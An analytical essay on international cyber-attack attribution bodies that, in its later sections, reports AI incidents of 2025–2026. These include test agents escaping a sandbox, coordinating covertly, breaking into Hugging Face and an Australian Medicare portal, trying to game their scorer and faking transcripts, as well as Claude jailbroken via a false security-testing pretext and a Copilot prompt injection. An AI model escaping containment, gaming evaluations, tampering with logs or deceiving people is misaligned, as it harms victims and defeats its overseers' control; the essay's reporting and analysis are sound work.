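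On 9 February 2018, malicious software disrupted the wireless network and website of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, during the opening ceremony. Parts of it resembled tools used by the Lazarus Group, hackers whom the US government ties to North Korea. The next month Kaspersky, a Russian security company, showed that a hidden record of how the program had been built matched Lazarus software but not the program's own code, because somebody had copied the record to frame North Korea. Anonymous American officials had already blamed Russian military intelligence, and in October 2020 the United States charged six of its officers over this and other attacks.

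Kaspersky exposed the false flag with evidence that other experts could check, but it did not say which government was responsible. American officials took 32 months to make that accusation formally. Most proposals for an international attribution body assume that it could both expose false flags and name the government responsible, but naming the government is much harder.

### Who would sit on it and what it could do

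Private organisations already make most public attributions. Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues, in *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution*, examined 82 incidents from 2016 to early 2018 in a catalogue of state-sponsored cyber operations. Private organisations alone, including companies and news media, had attributed 48 of them, governments alone had attributed 15, and both had attributed 7. Nobody had publicly attributed the other 12.

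The most detailed design builds on this private expertise. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a Microsoft-funded study by the American research organisation RAND, proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of 20 to 40 experts from companies, universities and research institutes. Members could come from companies such as CrowdStrike and Microsoft in the United States, Kaspersky in Russia and Huawei in China. Governments could volunteer information but could not join. Davis and colleagues expected that governments would withhold evidence, shape findings to suit themselves and steer the Consortium away from their own operations.

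Only the victim of an attack could ask for an investigation, and the Consortium would choose among the requests, much as the US Supreme Court chooses its cases. The victim would open its networks to a small team under a confidentiality agreement. Members would analyse the evidence separately, giving less weight to clues that are easy to fake, and then try to agree. Relevant parties could respond before publication. The public report would name the culprit, state how confident the members were and record any dissent, but it would not recommend punishment.

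Davis and colleagues wanted a permanent body because hackers reuse tools and servers, so one investigation can help solve the next. They otherwise admired the temporary inquiries into the Cheonan and flight MH17, which University of Washington (2017) also studied as possible models. Davis and colleagues thought the findings were generally accepted as credible because the inquiries had international members and published technical details. This overstates acceptance of the Cheonan inquiry, which many South Koreans distrusted.

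Three years earlier, *Confidence-Building Measures in Cyberspace*, from the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, had proposed a council of states. The think tank expected it to grow out of coalitions of governments that investigated attacks together, sometimes with companies. The council could recommend ways to de-escalate or refer a dispute to political bodies or courts. Grindal and colleagues note that it would handle only attacks that legally amount to armed conflict. Very few cyberattacks come close to that threshold, so the council would have had almost no cases. Grindal and colleagues also describe a Russian think tank's plan for an international cyber court, which would hear conflicts between governments, including those below the threshold.

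Microsoft changed its position on the role of governments in attribution. *From Articulation to Implementation* (Charney, English and colleagues, 2016) proposed that public and private experts work together. A year later, Microsoft's *An attribution organization to strengthen trust online* called for a non-governmental body whose reports no government could veto. Technology companies would supply most of the expertise and data, and outside specialists would review the findings.

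ICT4Peace, a foundation in Geneva, preferred a loose network. In *Trust and Attribution in Cyberspace*, Droz and Stauffacher (2018) suggested that governments, companies, universities and civil society groups should each investigate on their own and then review one another's results. They thought that involving such different groups would make accusations of bias hard to sustain. The experience of the chemical weapons inspectors in Syria suggests otherwise, since Russia accused them of bias for years even though it was a member of their organization.

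By 2020 none of these plans had made much progress. Two law professors, Shany and Schmitt (2020), tried to find out why in *An International Attribution Mechanism for Hostile Cyber Operations*, which drew on workshops with officials, academics and company executives. They still favoured an international mechanism but left most of its design open until someone had asked its likely users what they needed.

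| Proposal | Members | Cases | Evidence | Names states? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council, 2014 | States | Attacks that amount to armed conflict | Joint state investigations and company data | Yes | Advice on de-escalation, referral or enforcement |
| RAND, 2017 | Private and academic experts | Chosen from victims' requests | Victims' networks and volunteered data | Yes, in public | Left to others |
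| Microsoft, 2017 | Non-governmental experts | Major attacks on infrastructure, finance or the internet's core | Mainly company data | Yes, in public | Governments decide |
| ICT4Peace, 2018 | Governments, companies, academics and civil society | Members' own investigations | Use of secret material left open | Not specified | Not specified |
| Shany and Schmitt, 2020 | Officials, private experts or both | Left open | Left open | Yes, perhaps confidentially | Joint accusations or sanctions |

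### Secret intelligence and public proof

Investigators can usually learn more about an attacker's tools than about who gave the orders. Different states can also use the same tools. Grindal and colleagues mention EternalBlue, a method of breaking into computers that the US National Security Agency reportedly developed and that Russia, North Korea and Iran later used. A government may know who gave the orders from an informant or by tapping the attacker's communications, but publishing the proof could expose the source. The United States and Britain both hold that no law requires them to publish evidence when they accuse another state.

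In November 2014 hackers attacked Sony Pictures, leaked its emails and threatened cinemas over a comedy about the assassination of North Korea's leader. The FBI blamed North Korea within weeks but said that it could not share some of its evidence, and several security experts were unconvinced. In February 2016 a coalition of companies led by the analytics firm Novetta published technical evidence that linked the attack to the Lazarus Group, but the coalition did not accuse the North Korean state.

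Davis and colleagues cite Sony as a case that private investigators could attribute without government intelligence. The case supports them only in part, because the companies identified a group of hackers and left it to the FBI to accuse a government. In a better example, the American company Mandiant in 2013 linked thefts from at least 141 organisations to a unit of the Chinese army, and published more than 3,000 technical clues, such as internet addresses and fingerprints of malicious files. Mandiant admitted that publishing the clues would shorten the time they stayed useful. One critic argued that the company had not properly ruled out a false flag.

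When open evidence is not enough, the Consortium could say that only government intelligence would settle the case. This would be honest, but the accused state would probably present it as an acquittal. Alternatively, governments could show the body secret evidence in confidence, an option Shany and Schmitt list among the questions still to settle. Governments already hesitate to share intelligence with neutral observers, as the officers who watched the Cheonan investigation found, and would be even less willing to share it with a panel that included Russian and Chinese companies. Droz and Stauffacher want capable outsiders to be able to repeat every published analysis, which would be impossible if the conclusion depended on a secret source.

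Governments can sometimes publish more evidence than they say they can. In 2017 Davis and colleagues complained that American indictments of foreign hackers gave little evidence. Later indictments were more detailed, and *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, cites them as proof that states can share what they know. An indictment still presents only one side's case. The grand juries that approve such charges in the United States meet in secret and do not hear from the accused.

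An international body also could not force anyone to hand over evidence. A reader of the Internet Governance Project's 2017 review of the RAND plan called the plan naive because investigators need subpoenas and penalties for lying. In the Solar Sunrise case, the FBI could use court orders to follow the intruders through American internet providers. The Consortium's reply is that victims who ask for help will cooperate willingly. Their cooperation would give investigators access to the victims' own networks, but not to the foreign computers an attacker passed through.

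These limits matter less when the accused state is innocent. To stop a mistaken retaliation, investigators only have to show that the evidence against the suspect is forged or weak, as Kaspersky did with public technical clues. They do not have to learn who ordered the attack. A body that relied on open evidence would therefore be most useful when a state is wrongly accused, which is also when it could do most to prevent escalation. None of the five proposals makes preventing mistaken retaliation its main purpose; they are mostly meant to expose culprits and deter attacks.

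### Companies as judges

Companies that attribute attacks in place of governments have interests of their own. A security firm gains publicity by naming hackers quickly, and its rivals gain by disputing its findings. Some firms also have ties to governments. Davis and colleagues report accusations that Kaspersky ignored suspected Russian attacks. They also note that the CIA's investment fund helped to finance FireEye, the American company that bought Mandiant, and that FireEye's chief executive had reservations about publicising attacks backed by the United States.

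Proponents hope that a varied enough membership will cancel out members' national loyalties, and that published dissents will show where members disagreed. But a panel containing both CrowdStrike and Huawei might split along national lines in the cases that matter most. A divided report would let each government quote the part that suits it, much as the Security Council's vague statement on the sinking of the Cheonan did.

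CSIS doubts that a private body would accuse a powerful state. It asked organisations that had considered taking on attribution what they would do if the evidence pointed to China or the United States. They hedged, but were more willing to name weak states such as North Korea. Mandiant's report shows that a company can accuse a major power, but Mandiant was an American company accusing China. It is less clear whether companies would accuse a government that can close their offices or cancel their contracts.

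Funding is a related problem. Companies that sell investigations have little reason to give them to an international body for free, and governments have little reason to finance a body that may expose their spies. Davis and colleagues suggest that charities fund it at first, or technology and telecommunications firms such as Microsoft. Microsoft could then be paying for investigations of attacks on its own software, so the body would need strict rules to keep donors out of its investigations.

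### How quickly it could report

None of the proposals sets a deadline for a finding. The companies that investigated the Sony attack took fifteen months to publish their findings, and the United States had imposed new sanctions on North Korea more than a year earlier, in January 2015. A permanent body with its own records should be faster than a coalition formed after the attack, but it would still have to obtain access, compare analyses and hear responses.

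Shany and Schmitt find encouragement in Britain's response to the poisoning of a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England, on 4 March 2018. Britain accused Russia and expelled 23 diplomats, then asked the OPCW to examine the nerve agent. The OPCW confirmed the British identification of the poison in a summary on 12 April. Since British scientists had not needed help identifying it, Shany and Schmitt conclude that the government wanted independent confirmation to make its accusation more credible.

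Britain's allies acted before that confirmation. By 27 March, twenty of them had moved to expel more than 100 Russian diplomats in total. The OPCW's finding may have helped Britain defend these measures, but it cannot have persuaded the allies to take them, so it is weak evidence that an attribution body would rally other states. The Syrian air strikes, a much harsher response, also came before an independent finding.

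A government can wait longer after most cyberattacks than after a missile strike. In 2017 the United States took seven months to publicly blame North Korea for WannaCry, ransomware that had locked computers around the world. A slow inquiry could still inform sanctions or a criminal case, but it would be much less useful if an attack had cut off a country's electricity during a military crisis and commanders thought an invasion was about to follow.

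### Why no government has created one

The states best able to establish such a body have the least need for it. The workshops held by Shany and Schmitt suggested that governments with strong intelligence services can identify attackers alone or with allies, and have their own means of responding. Some also prefer the rules to stay vague because a clear finding that an operation was unlawful could later be used against their own operations, while they expect their adversaries to ignore the law anyway.

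CSIS concluded from interviews with officials in several countries that most major powers regard the decision about who attacked them as part of their sovereignty. The think tank predicts that no state will delegate it. The European Union's sanctions rules likewise call attribution to a state a "sovereign political decision".

A government may choose not to accuse anyone of a cyberattack because it wants to hide its weaknesses or avoid pressure to retaliate. Shany and Schmitt cite a survey of eleven prominent cyber operations between 2012 and 2017 in which a state was suspected, and in five of them the victim's government never officially accused anyone. The Consortium would respect this choice by investigating only when the victim asks, but Davis and colleagues admit that it may be unclear who the victim is. The victim of an attack on Ukraine's electricity network could have been the control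 centre, the government or the customers who lost power. If a private company asked for an inquiry, the Consortium could publish an accusation that the company's own government had decided not to make.

The usual reply is that an international body would add to national attribution without replacing it. CSIS is unconvinced because it thinks a finding has little value unless the organisation behind it can act. It also rejects the comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the early proposals used as a model. That agency checks whether states comply with a nuclear treaty and can report violations to the Security Council, but no comparable treaty covers cyberattacks. Nuclear programmes also need large facilities, while Droz and Stauffacher observe that a few people in a room can launch a serious cyberattack.

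CSIS would instead leave the judgment to the victim's government, which would then try to persuade others. It offers twelve questions to guide that judgment, starting with the suspect's public hostility and strategic interests. In 1998 these would have pointed to Iraq, and CSIS's advice that criminals are unlikely to attack military targets would have led investigators away from the teenagers responsible. The questions about motive work better for the 2018 Olympics, since the organisers had banned Russia's team over doping while North Korea was using the Games to improve relations with the South. Later questions cover technical evidence and the past accuracy of those who supply it, but a government in a hurry may decide before reaching them.

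Smaller states have more to gain from an international attribution body than larger ones. Many depend heavily on computer networks but cannot investigate an attack or punish a powerful attacker without help, and Shany and Schmitt identify them as the most natural users of a new body. Shany and Schmitt also think it could help governments planning a joint accusation, and organisations such as the European Union, whose courts may ask for the evidence behind sanctions. Smaller states would still need others to provide most of the money and expertise.

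The CyberPeace Institute, which Microsoft, Mastercard and the Hewlett Foundation backed in 2019, is the closest thing so far to an international attribution body. Shany and Schmitt describe it as a source of information that helps others attribute attacks, rather than as an attribution body.

### Where the UN process stands in 2026

The United Nations has dealt with attribution mainly by telling states how to make accusations. In 2015 a group of government experts that included all five permanent members of the Security Council agreed that accusations of wrongful acts "should be substantiated". They also said that a state should consider all relevant information after an incident, including its wider context and the difficulty of attribution. This second rule is sound, although according to CSIS, Russia proposed it to create a basis for objecting to future accusations.

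The 2015 rules are voluntary and do not specify how much evidence is enough or who should check it. Talks among the experts broke down in 2017, and Grindal and colleagues report that unequal ability to trace attacks was said to be one reason. In 2021, all UN members endorsed the rules through a working group open to every state. CSIS calls this endorsement politically binding, which is weaker than legally binding.

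The working group's successor finished in July 2025, when member states agreed by consensus to set up a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, to continue the talks from 2026. The forum's subjects include threats, the voluntary rules, international law and help for countries with weak defences. It has no mandate to investigate an attack or name a culprit. Because it takes decisions by consensus, a state that expects to face accusations could block any attempt to give it that mandate.

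Since 2024 the UN has run a directory of diplomatic and technical contacts that makes it easier for governments to talk before they accuse each other. A government can use it to ask a suspected state for an explanation or for help in tracing an attack. The suspected state doesn't have to answer, and the UN doesn't check any answer it gives.

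## AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 and who established the facts

No international body investigates cyberattacks, so the facts about some of the first serious AI incidents came mainly from the companies whose systems were involved, and how soon they emerged depended largely on who held the records. In November 2025 Anthropic, an AI developer, accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using its Claude model to spy on about 30 organisations. In June 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got into an Australian government health portal, but nobody noticed until August. In July other agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets.

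| Step | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal | Spying with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July 2026 | 18 June 2026 | Under way by mid-September 2025 |
| First to notice | Hugging Face, by 13 July | OpenAI, in August | Anthropic, in mid-September |
| Victim learns who was responsible | 20 July | 10 September | Not public |
| Public learns who was blamed | 21 July | Late September | November 2025 |
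| Outside examination | Report by METR and Redwood Research, 26 August | Parliamentary hearing, 6 October | Little published evidence to examine |

### How the two companies found the culprit

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It ran the models as agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep them off the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Some agents got out through an internal service that supplied software packages and looked for information about the test. On the weekend of 11 and 12 July, they broke into Hugging Face's internal systems using login credentials that other people had left exposed online and flaws in the company's software.

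Hugging Face's monitoring system flagged the intrusion, and the company shut the agents out on Monday 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) first made the attack public three days later. The company had recorded more than 17,000 actions and was sure that an autonomous AI agent system had run the attack from start to finish. It did not know which model the agents used, but thought the attacker might have broken the safeguards on a commercial model or downloaded a model that had none. It reported the attack to law enforcement but accused nobody.

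Hugging Face's staff used AI to read the records. They first tried commercial models, but the models' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own computers, and did in hours what would usually have taken days. They learned what the intruders had done, but not who owned the intruders. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described an attack by an unidentified agent.

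On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in its research systems, but staff did not connect it with Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes how they made the connection on 20 July. They found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its attacker had taken them. Its records also contained the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this his favourite detail because OpenAI was trying to help when it discovered that it was responsible.

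OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility on 21 July, eight days after Hugging Face shut the agents out and five days after Hugging Face blamed an AI agent. Neither company's records would have been enough alone. The server name in Hugging Face's records could have meant that OpenAI was another victim and the attacker was passing through its computers. OpenAI could see that its agents had collected credentials, but not everything they had done with them. The identification is unusually strong because the two sets of records matched even though OpenAI had a strong interest in their not matching.

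### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI said in its admission that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but the technical report it published on 26 August showed that OpenAI had seen much of the same behaviour weeks before Hugging Face saw anything.

In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on the internal package service. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission, and around the same time an internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access. On 27 June another alert led on-call staff to agents taking the ExploitGym test. The staff saw that the agents were communicating through the package service, but advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test.

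Heavy traffic from the agents knocked out the package service on 4 July. Investigators then found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its tests on 7 July, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not grasped what the message board meant. Agents set up a new message board the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

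These admissions make the report more credible, since a company trying only to protect itself would have left them out. Still, OpenAI chose what to include, and no outsider could have discovered the missed alerts unless OpenAI disclosed them. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings. But CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, so it was less free to contradict OpenAI than an outside investigator would have been.

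### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI also let outsiders examine part of the evidence. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, joined them under contract to METR. One of them recalls in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that they started a week before OpenAI gave a detailed public account at a security conference. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit from 29 July but invited them back twice in August to fill gaps in the data, and they spent six days there in all.

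*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the three investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI defined the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, but almost every record they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) accordingly gives the scope as the week of 7 to 13 July.

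The mandate had seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why. Six resembled questions METR had earlier proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators could not examine the events of May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems or how training had produced the behaviour. They also could not assess the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned repairs.

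The investigators had good access during that week. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and written reasoning). They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers at some length. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not question the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

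OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except the scope and terms of the work. It allowed only thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning and cut some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators said OpenAI had made no important cuts beyond those they pointed out. They also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some of their drafting decisions. Unlike a Hague commission, which had to satisfy both sides, these investigators had agreed their terms with the company they were investigating.

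They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated on the message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale. OpenAI had not instructed them to attack Hugging Face. Each agent was supposed to exploit a specific weakness in a target program, but many had tasks that could not be completed this way, which led them to look for ways to cheat.

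The investigation changed the explanation of why the agents had attacked. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a summary in which Hugging Face inferred from its own records that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. OpenAI had said much the same in July. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the required answer for any task. They held back because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. The new explanation is more convincing because agents that could already produce the answers had little reason to steal them.

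The investigators' account would have been much less complete if they had stopped after the two days first planned. OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. In mid-August it added 1,196, some of them duplicates, by searching for any agent that had used the main message board. To test whether the set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's activity. Cotra said in a New York Times report, carried by The Indian Express, that they had understood the complex way the agents organised themselves only on their last day at OpenAI.

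Some of the evidence may also have been false. The agents had tried to deceive the scorer by tampering with their own transcripts, and at least 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries they had faked. Every fake the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but they could not rule out that they had missed more convincing ones.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, objected that the investigation covered only a small part of the incident. He considered the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems probably more important, and the public knows about that attack mostly from OpenAI's own account. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee at the AI Now Institute, said trade secrets don't justify limiting access, since outside experts already inspect nuclear and aircraft systems. METR itself thinks a full investigation would have to trace such behaviour to its causes in training, which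 could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### AI tools that repeated the agents' excuses

Three people had six days to analyse more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. This was too much for them to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The summaries from these agents often reflected the point of view of the agent whose transcript was being summarised.

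In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change sound harmless. The AI summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then used a second AI tool to review the case. Its review said the summary had perhaps made the behaviour sound too serious, because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

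Wijk told The New York Times that the AI analysis was "very credulous". Greenblatt jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation", after "slop", slang for careless AI output. One tool omitted a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to protect the agents, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. The tools produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators checked what they could by hand.

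A tool that accepts an agent's excuses can still count messages correctly or find the hour when an attack began, but it is much less reliable on whether the agents knew they were doing wrong. Wijk and colleagues warn that their examples may make the agents look better than they were. Their explanation of the motive has some independent support, since it fits the fact that the agents already had the answers. Hugging Face also used an AI model to analyse the attack, but that model was unrelated to the attackers and was used mostly to reconstruct actions rather than intentions.

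### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent undergoing tests broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and obtained non-public figures without the government's knowledge. OpenAI discovered this in August while reviewing older tests because of the Hugging Face attack. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent this notice by email to a publicly listed address.

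Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the intrusion public in late September and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Sam Altman, who heads the company, had declined to attend.

Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted the victims. He also said his colleagues had seen the matter as technical and so had written to technical staff rather than ministers, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He now thought it better to warn early, even with incomplete information. The week before, OpenAI had notified the New South Wales government of another intrusion within 48 hours.

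Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the Medicare intrusion might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. The agents had obtained data, some of it non-public, from at least five federal and state websites. OpenAI said the data included no personal health records.

At the hearing, members of parliament could ask in public about matters that METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine, such as why OpenAI had waited and who had decided to write to a general address. However, most of their information about what the agent had done came from OpenAI. The government has set up a task force to investigate, is reviewing its computer systems and is considering whether OpenAI broke Australian law. Emails and text messages in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays and worries in Canberra as well,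 so OpenAI may not have been responsible for all the lost time.

OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It is using its own AI models to search about 50 petabytes of records for more incidents, at a cost of over $500,000 a day. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar intrusions into Australian government websites. Both companies were searching their own records, and a government that had failed to notice an intrusion would struggle to check a company's claim that there were no others.

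Australia is considering a legal duty to report such incidents, and Kwon said that OpenAI would support one. In the United States, reporting was still voluntary after the Hugging Face attack. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that this left him unsure whether the attack was unprecedented.

### Anthropic's accusation against a Chinese group

In the Claude case, people had directed the attack, and Anthropic, the developer, had to identify them. It noticed unusual activity in mid-September 2025 and published its account in November. It named the attackers GTG-1002 and said with high confidence that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Knutsson's Fox News article, *Chinese hackers turned AI tools into an automated attack machine*, the attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government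 bodies, and broke into a few.

Anthropic relied mainly on the record of what the attackers had asked Claude to do. They had split the operation into small, innocent-looking steps and told Claude it was working for a security team running authorised tests. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people stepped in for major decisions. It also reported that Claude sometimes invented credentials or mistook public information for secrets.

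A developer is well placed to know these things because it can read the attackers' instructions and the model's replies. Anthropic also had little reason to invent a failure of its own safeguards, although catching the attackers was good publicity. But instructions to a model do not usually show who employs the person writing them. Anthropic needed other evidence to link the accounts to the Chinese state, and it did not publish that evidence.

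Security researchers complained that they could check very little because Anthropic had not named the victims or released technical clues that other defenders could compare with their own records. Mandiant had released such clues with its 2013 report on a Chinese army unit. Chinese officials rejected Anthropic's accusation and said that China opposed hacking.

Anthropic's description of how the attackers used Claude is probably accurate. Its attribution to the Chinese state may also be right, but outsiders can't check it because the company didn't publish the evidence behind it. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold that evidence, such as protecting the victims, but a government would struggle to persuade a sceptical ally without it.

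### ARTEX, a tool that many attackers share

Attackers can also use AI systems that no single developer can monitor. In July 2026 a programmer published ARTEX, a tool for testing the security of computer networks, on the code-sharing site GitHub. It has no AI model of its own, so its agents rely on models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The programmer removed it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate.

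The FBI issued an advisory about the AI hacking tool ARTEX on 13 November. IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) reports that, in the fastest case, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. In early November, more than 1,600 control panels for the tool were visible on the internet. Criminals had used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions and obtained personal data on about 67,000 people.

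Attackers also used the tool in October against ConnectWise, an American company whose software other firms use to manage computer networks. They tried to log in to the Microsoft cloud accounts of more than 2,250 customers, according to the FBI statement quoted in Yeni Şafak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks* (2026). The security firm Huntress identified at least 162 compromised customers, so most of these attempts may have failed. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports that Microsoft blamed a group it calls Storm-0940 and considers aligned with China.

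Both thieves and suspected state hackers use ARTEX, so investigators who find it in a network learn how the attacker worked but very little about who it was. The widely shared EternalBlue hacking method created the same difficulty. The attacker's choice of AI model is not much better evidence of identity. The FBI found that attackers using ARTEX most often chose Chinese models, but Hugging Face, an American company, also used a Chinese model to investigate the attack on itself.

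Anthropic could study GTG-1002 because the group's requests passed through Anthropic's service. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on private computers leaves the developer no record of those requests, so investigators have to rely on what the victims' systems recorded and on any servers they can seize.

### Tension between governments

None of the reports on these incidents describes sanctions, expulsions or military moves by one government against another. The attack on Hugging Face involved two American companies, and the one responsible admitted it within days. If the agents had belonged to a Chinese company, American officials would have had to decide whether to believe the attack was an accident, and most of the evidence for that would have been in the company's own transcripts.

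In the Claude case, the accusation against the Chinese state came from an American company, Anthropic. That may have made it easier for both governments to take the matter no further, since neither had publicly promised to act on Anthropic's findings. Microsoft likewise publicly attributed the ConnectWise attack. Both cases resemble earlier cyberattacks, in which private companies often named suspects without committing a government to respond.

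Australia is an American ally, and Albanese criticized OpenAI rather than the US government. His government still wants American AI companies to invest in the country, and it has responded with a task force and possible new rules. If Services Australia had discovered the intrusion by itself in June, it would have seen an unknown visitor taking data from a government health system, and might well have suspected a foreign intelligence service. It didn't have to guess, because it learned of the intrusion from an email that also identified who was responsible.

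## How an inquiry into a serious AI incident would work

Australia had no reason to suspect the United States of ordering the Medicare intrusion, but a rival government in the same position would. In Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, Zilan Qian of the think tank GovAI imagines an American agent hacking a Chinese website, or the reverse. Each government would need a way to convince the other that nobody had ordered the attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, another researcher, Christopher LaRoche, says it is unclear how either government could do that.

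No government is publicly known to have faced this problem after a serious attack, so this section uses an invented case. One winter night, AI agents shut down a power utility and leave two million people without electricity for nine hours, but nobody dies. The victim state is in a border dispute with a rival, and the agents' network traffic leads to servers owned by an AI developer in the rival state. The developer and the rival government both deny ordering an attack.

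### Three explanations for one blackout

The developer's agents may have acted without instruction, for example after breaking out of a test. The rival state may have directed them, either through the developer or by running the model itself. Or an outsider, such as a criminal group or a third state, may be to blame. The outsider could have stolen a login, copied the model, sent the attack through the developer's servers to frame the developer, or planted instructions on a web page that the agents then read and followed.

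The events of 2026 make it plausible that the agents acted alone, a claim that would have sounded like an excuse a few years ago. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes 122 cyber tests run in July by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models. The institute deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards. In 10 of the tests, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions. One agent invented several identities to persuade a real programmer to accept malicious code, and edited its earlier activity when somebody challenged it.

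Outsiders can also turn an agent against its owner. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a security test in which an email containing malicious instructions made Microsoft's Copilot agent reveal private information without the user's knowledge. AI may also make false flags easier. Joe Saunders, who runs a security company, says in IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution* that convincing false flags used to take a lot of expertise, but AI can help an attacker imitate another group's style, language or choice of servers. His warning is reasonable, although security companies benefit from such warnings.

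### The evidence and who holds it

Ezell and colleagues want investigators of agent incidents to have activity logs, documentation of the system, access to the system, and information about the tools the agents used. They were mainly considering incidents that a developer wants to understand. In a dispute between rivals, investigators also need evidence about the people behind the agents, and they have to consider that evidence may be forged.

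| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can show | How someone could fake or spoil it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent logs, including instructions, written reasoning and actions | The developer, or whoever ran a copied model | Whether anyone told the agents to attack | Delete or rewrite entries; agents can tamper with them too |
| Account and computing records | The developer and cloud companies | Whose login started the agents, and on which machines | Use a stolen login or a front company |
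| Model provenance, meaning which version of which model acted | The developer, and anyone with a copy | Whether the attacker used the developer's model | Imitate the model's habits, or falsely claim that someone stole it |
| The victim's forensics | The utility and its security firms | What the agents did and which servers they used | Plant another group's tools, or wipe machines |
| Outside services' records | Internet providers and websites that host files or code | Times and addresses that neither state controls | Open accounts under false names |
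| Intelligence | The victim state and its allies | Whether officials planned the attack or knew of it | Feed false messages to eavesdroppers, or exaggerate what a source said |

The victim can often show which servers an attack came from, but the accused usually holds the instructions that started it. A neutral inquiry therefore needs more cooperation from the accused than the Cheonan investigation did, because the Cheonan investigators could recover the torpedo parts from the seabed themselves.

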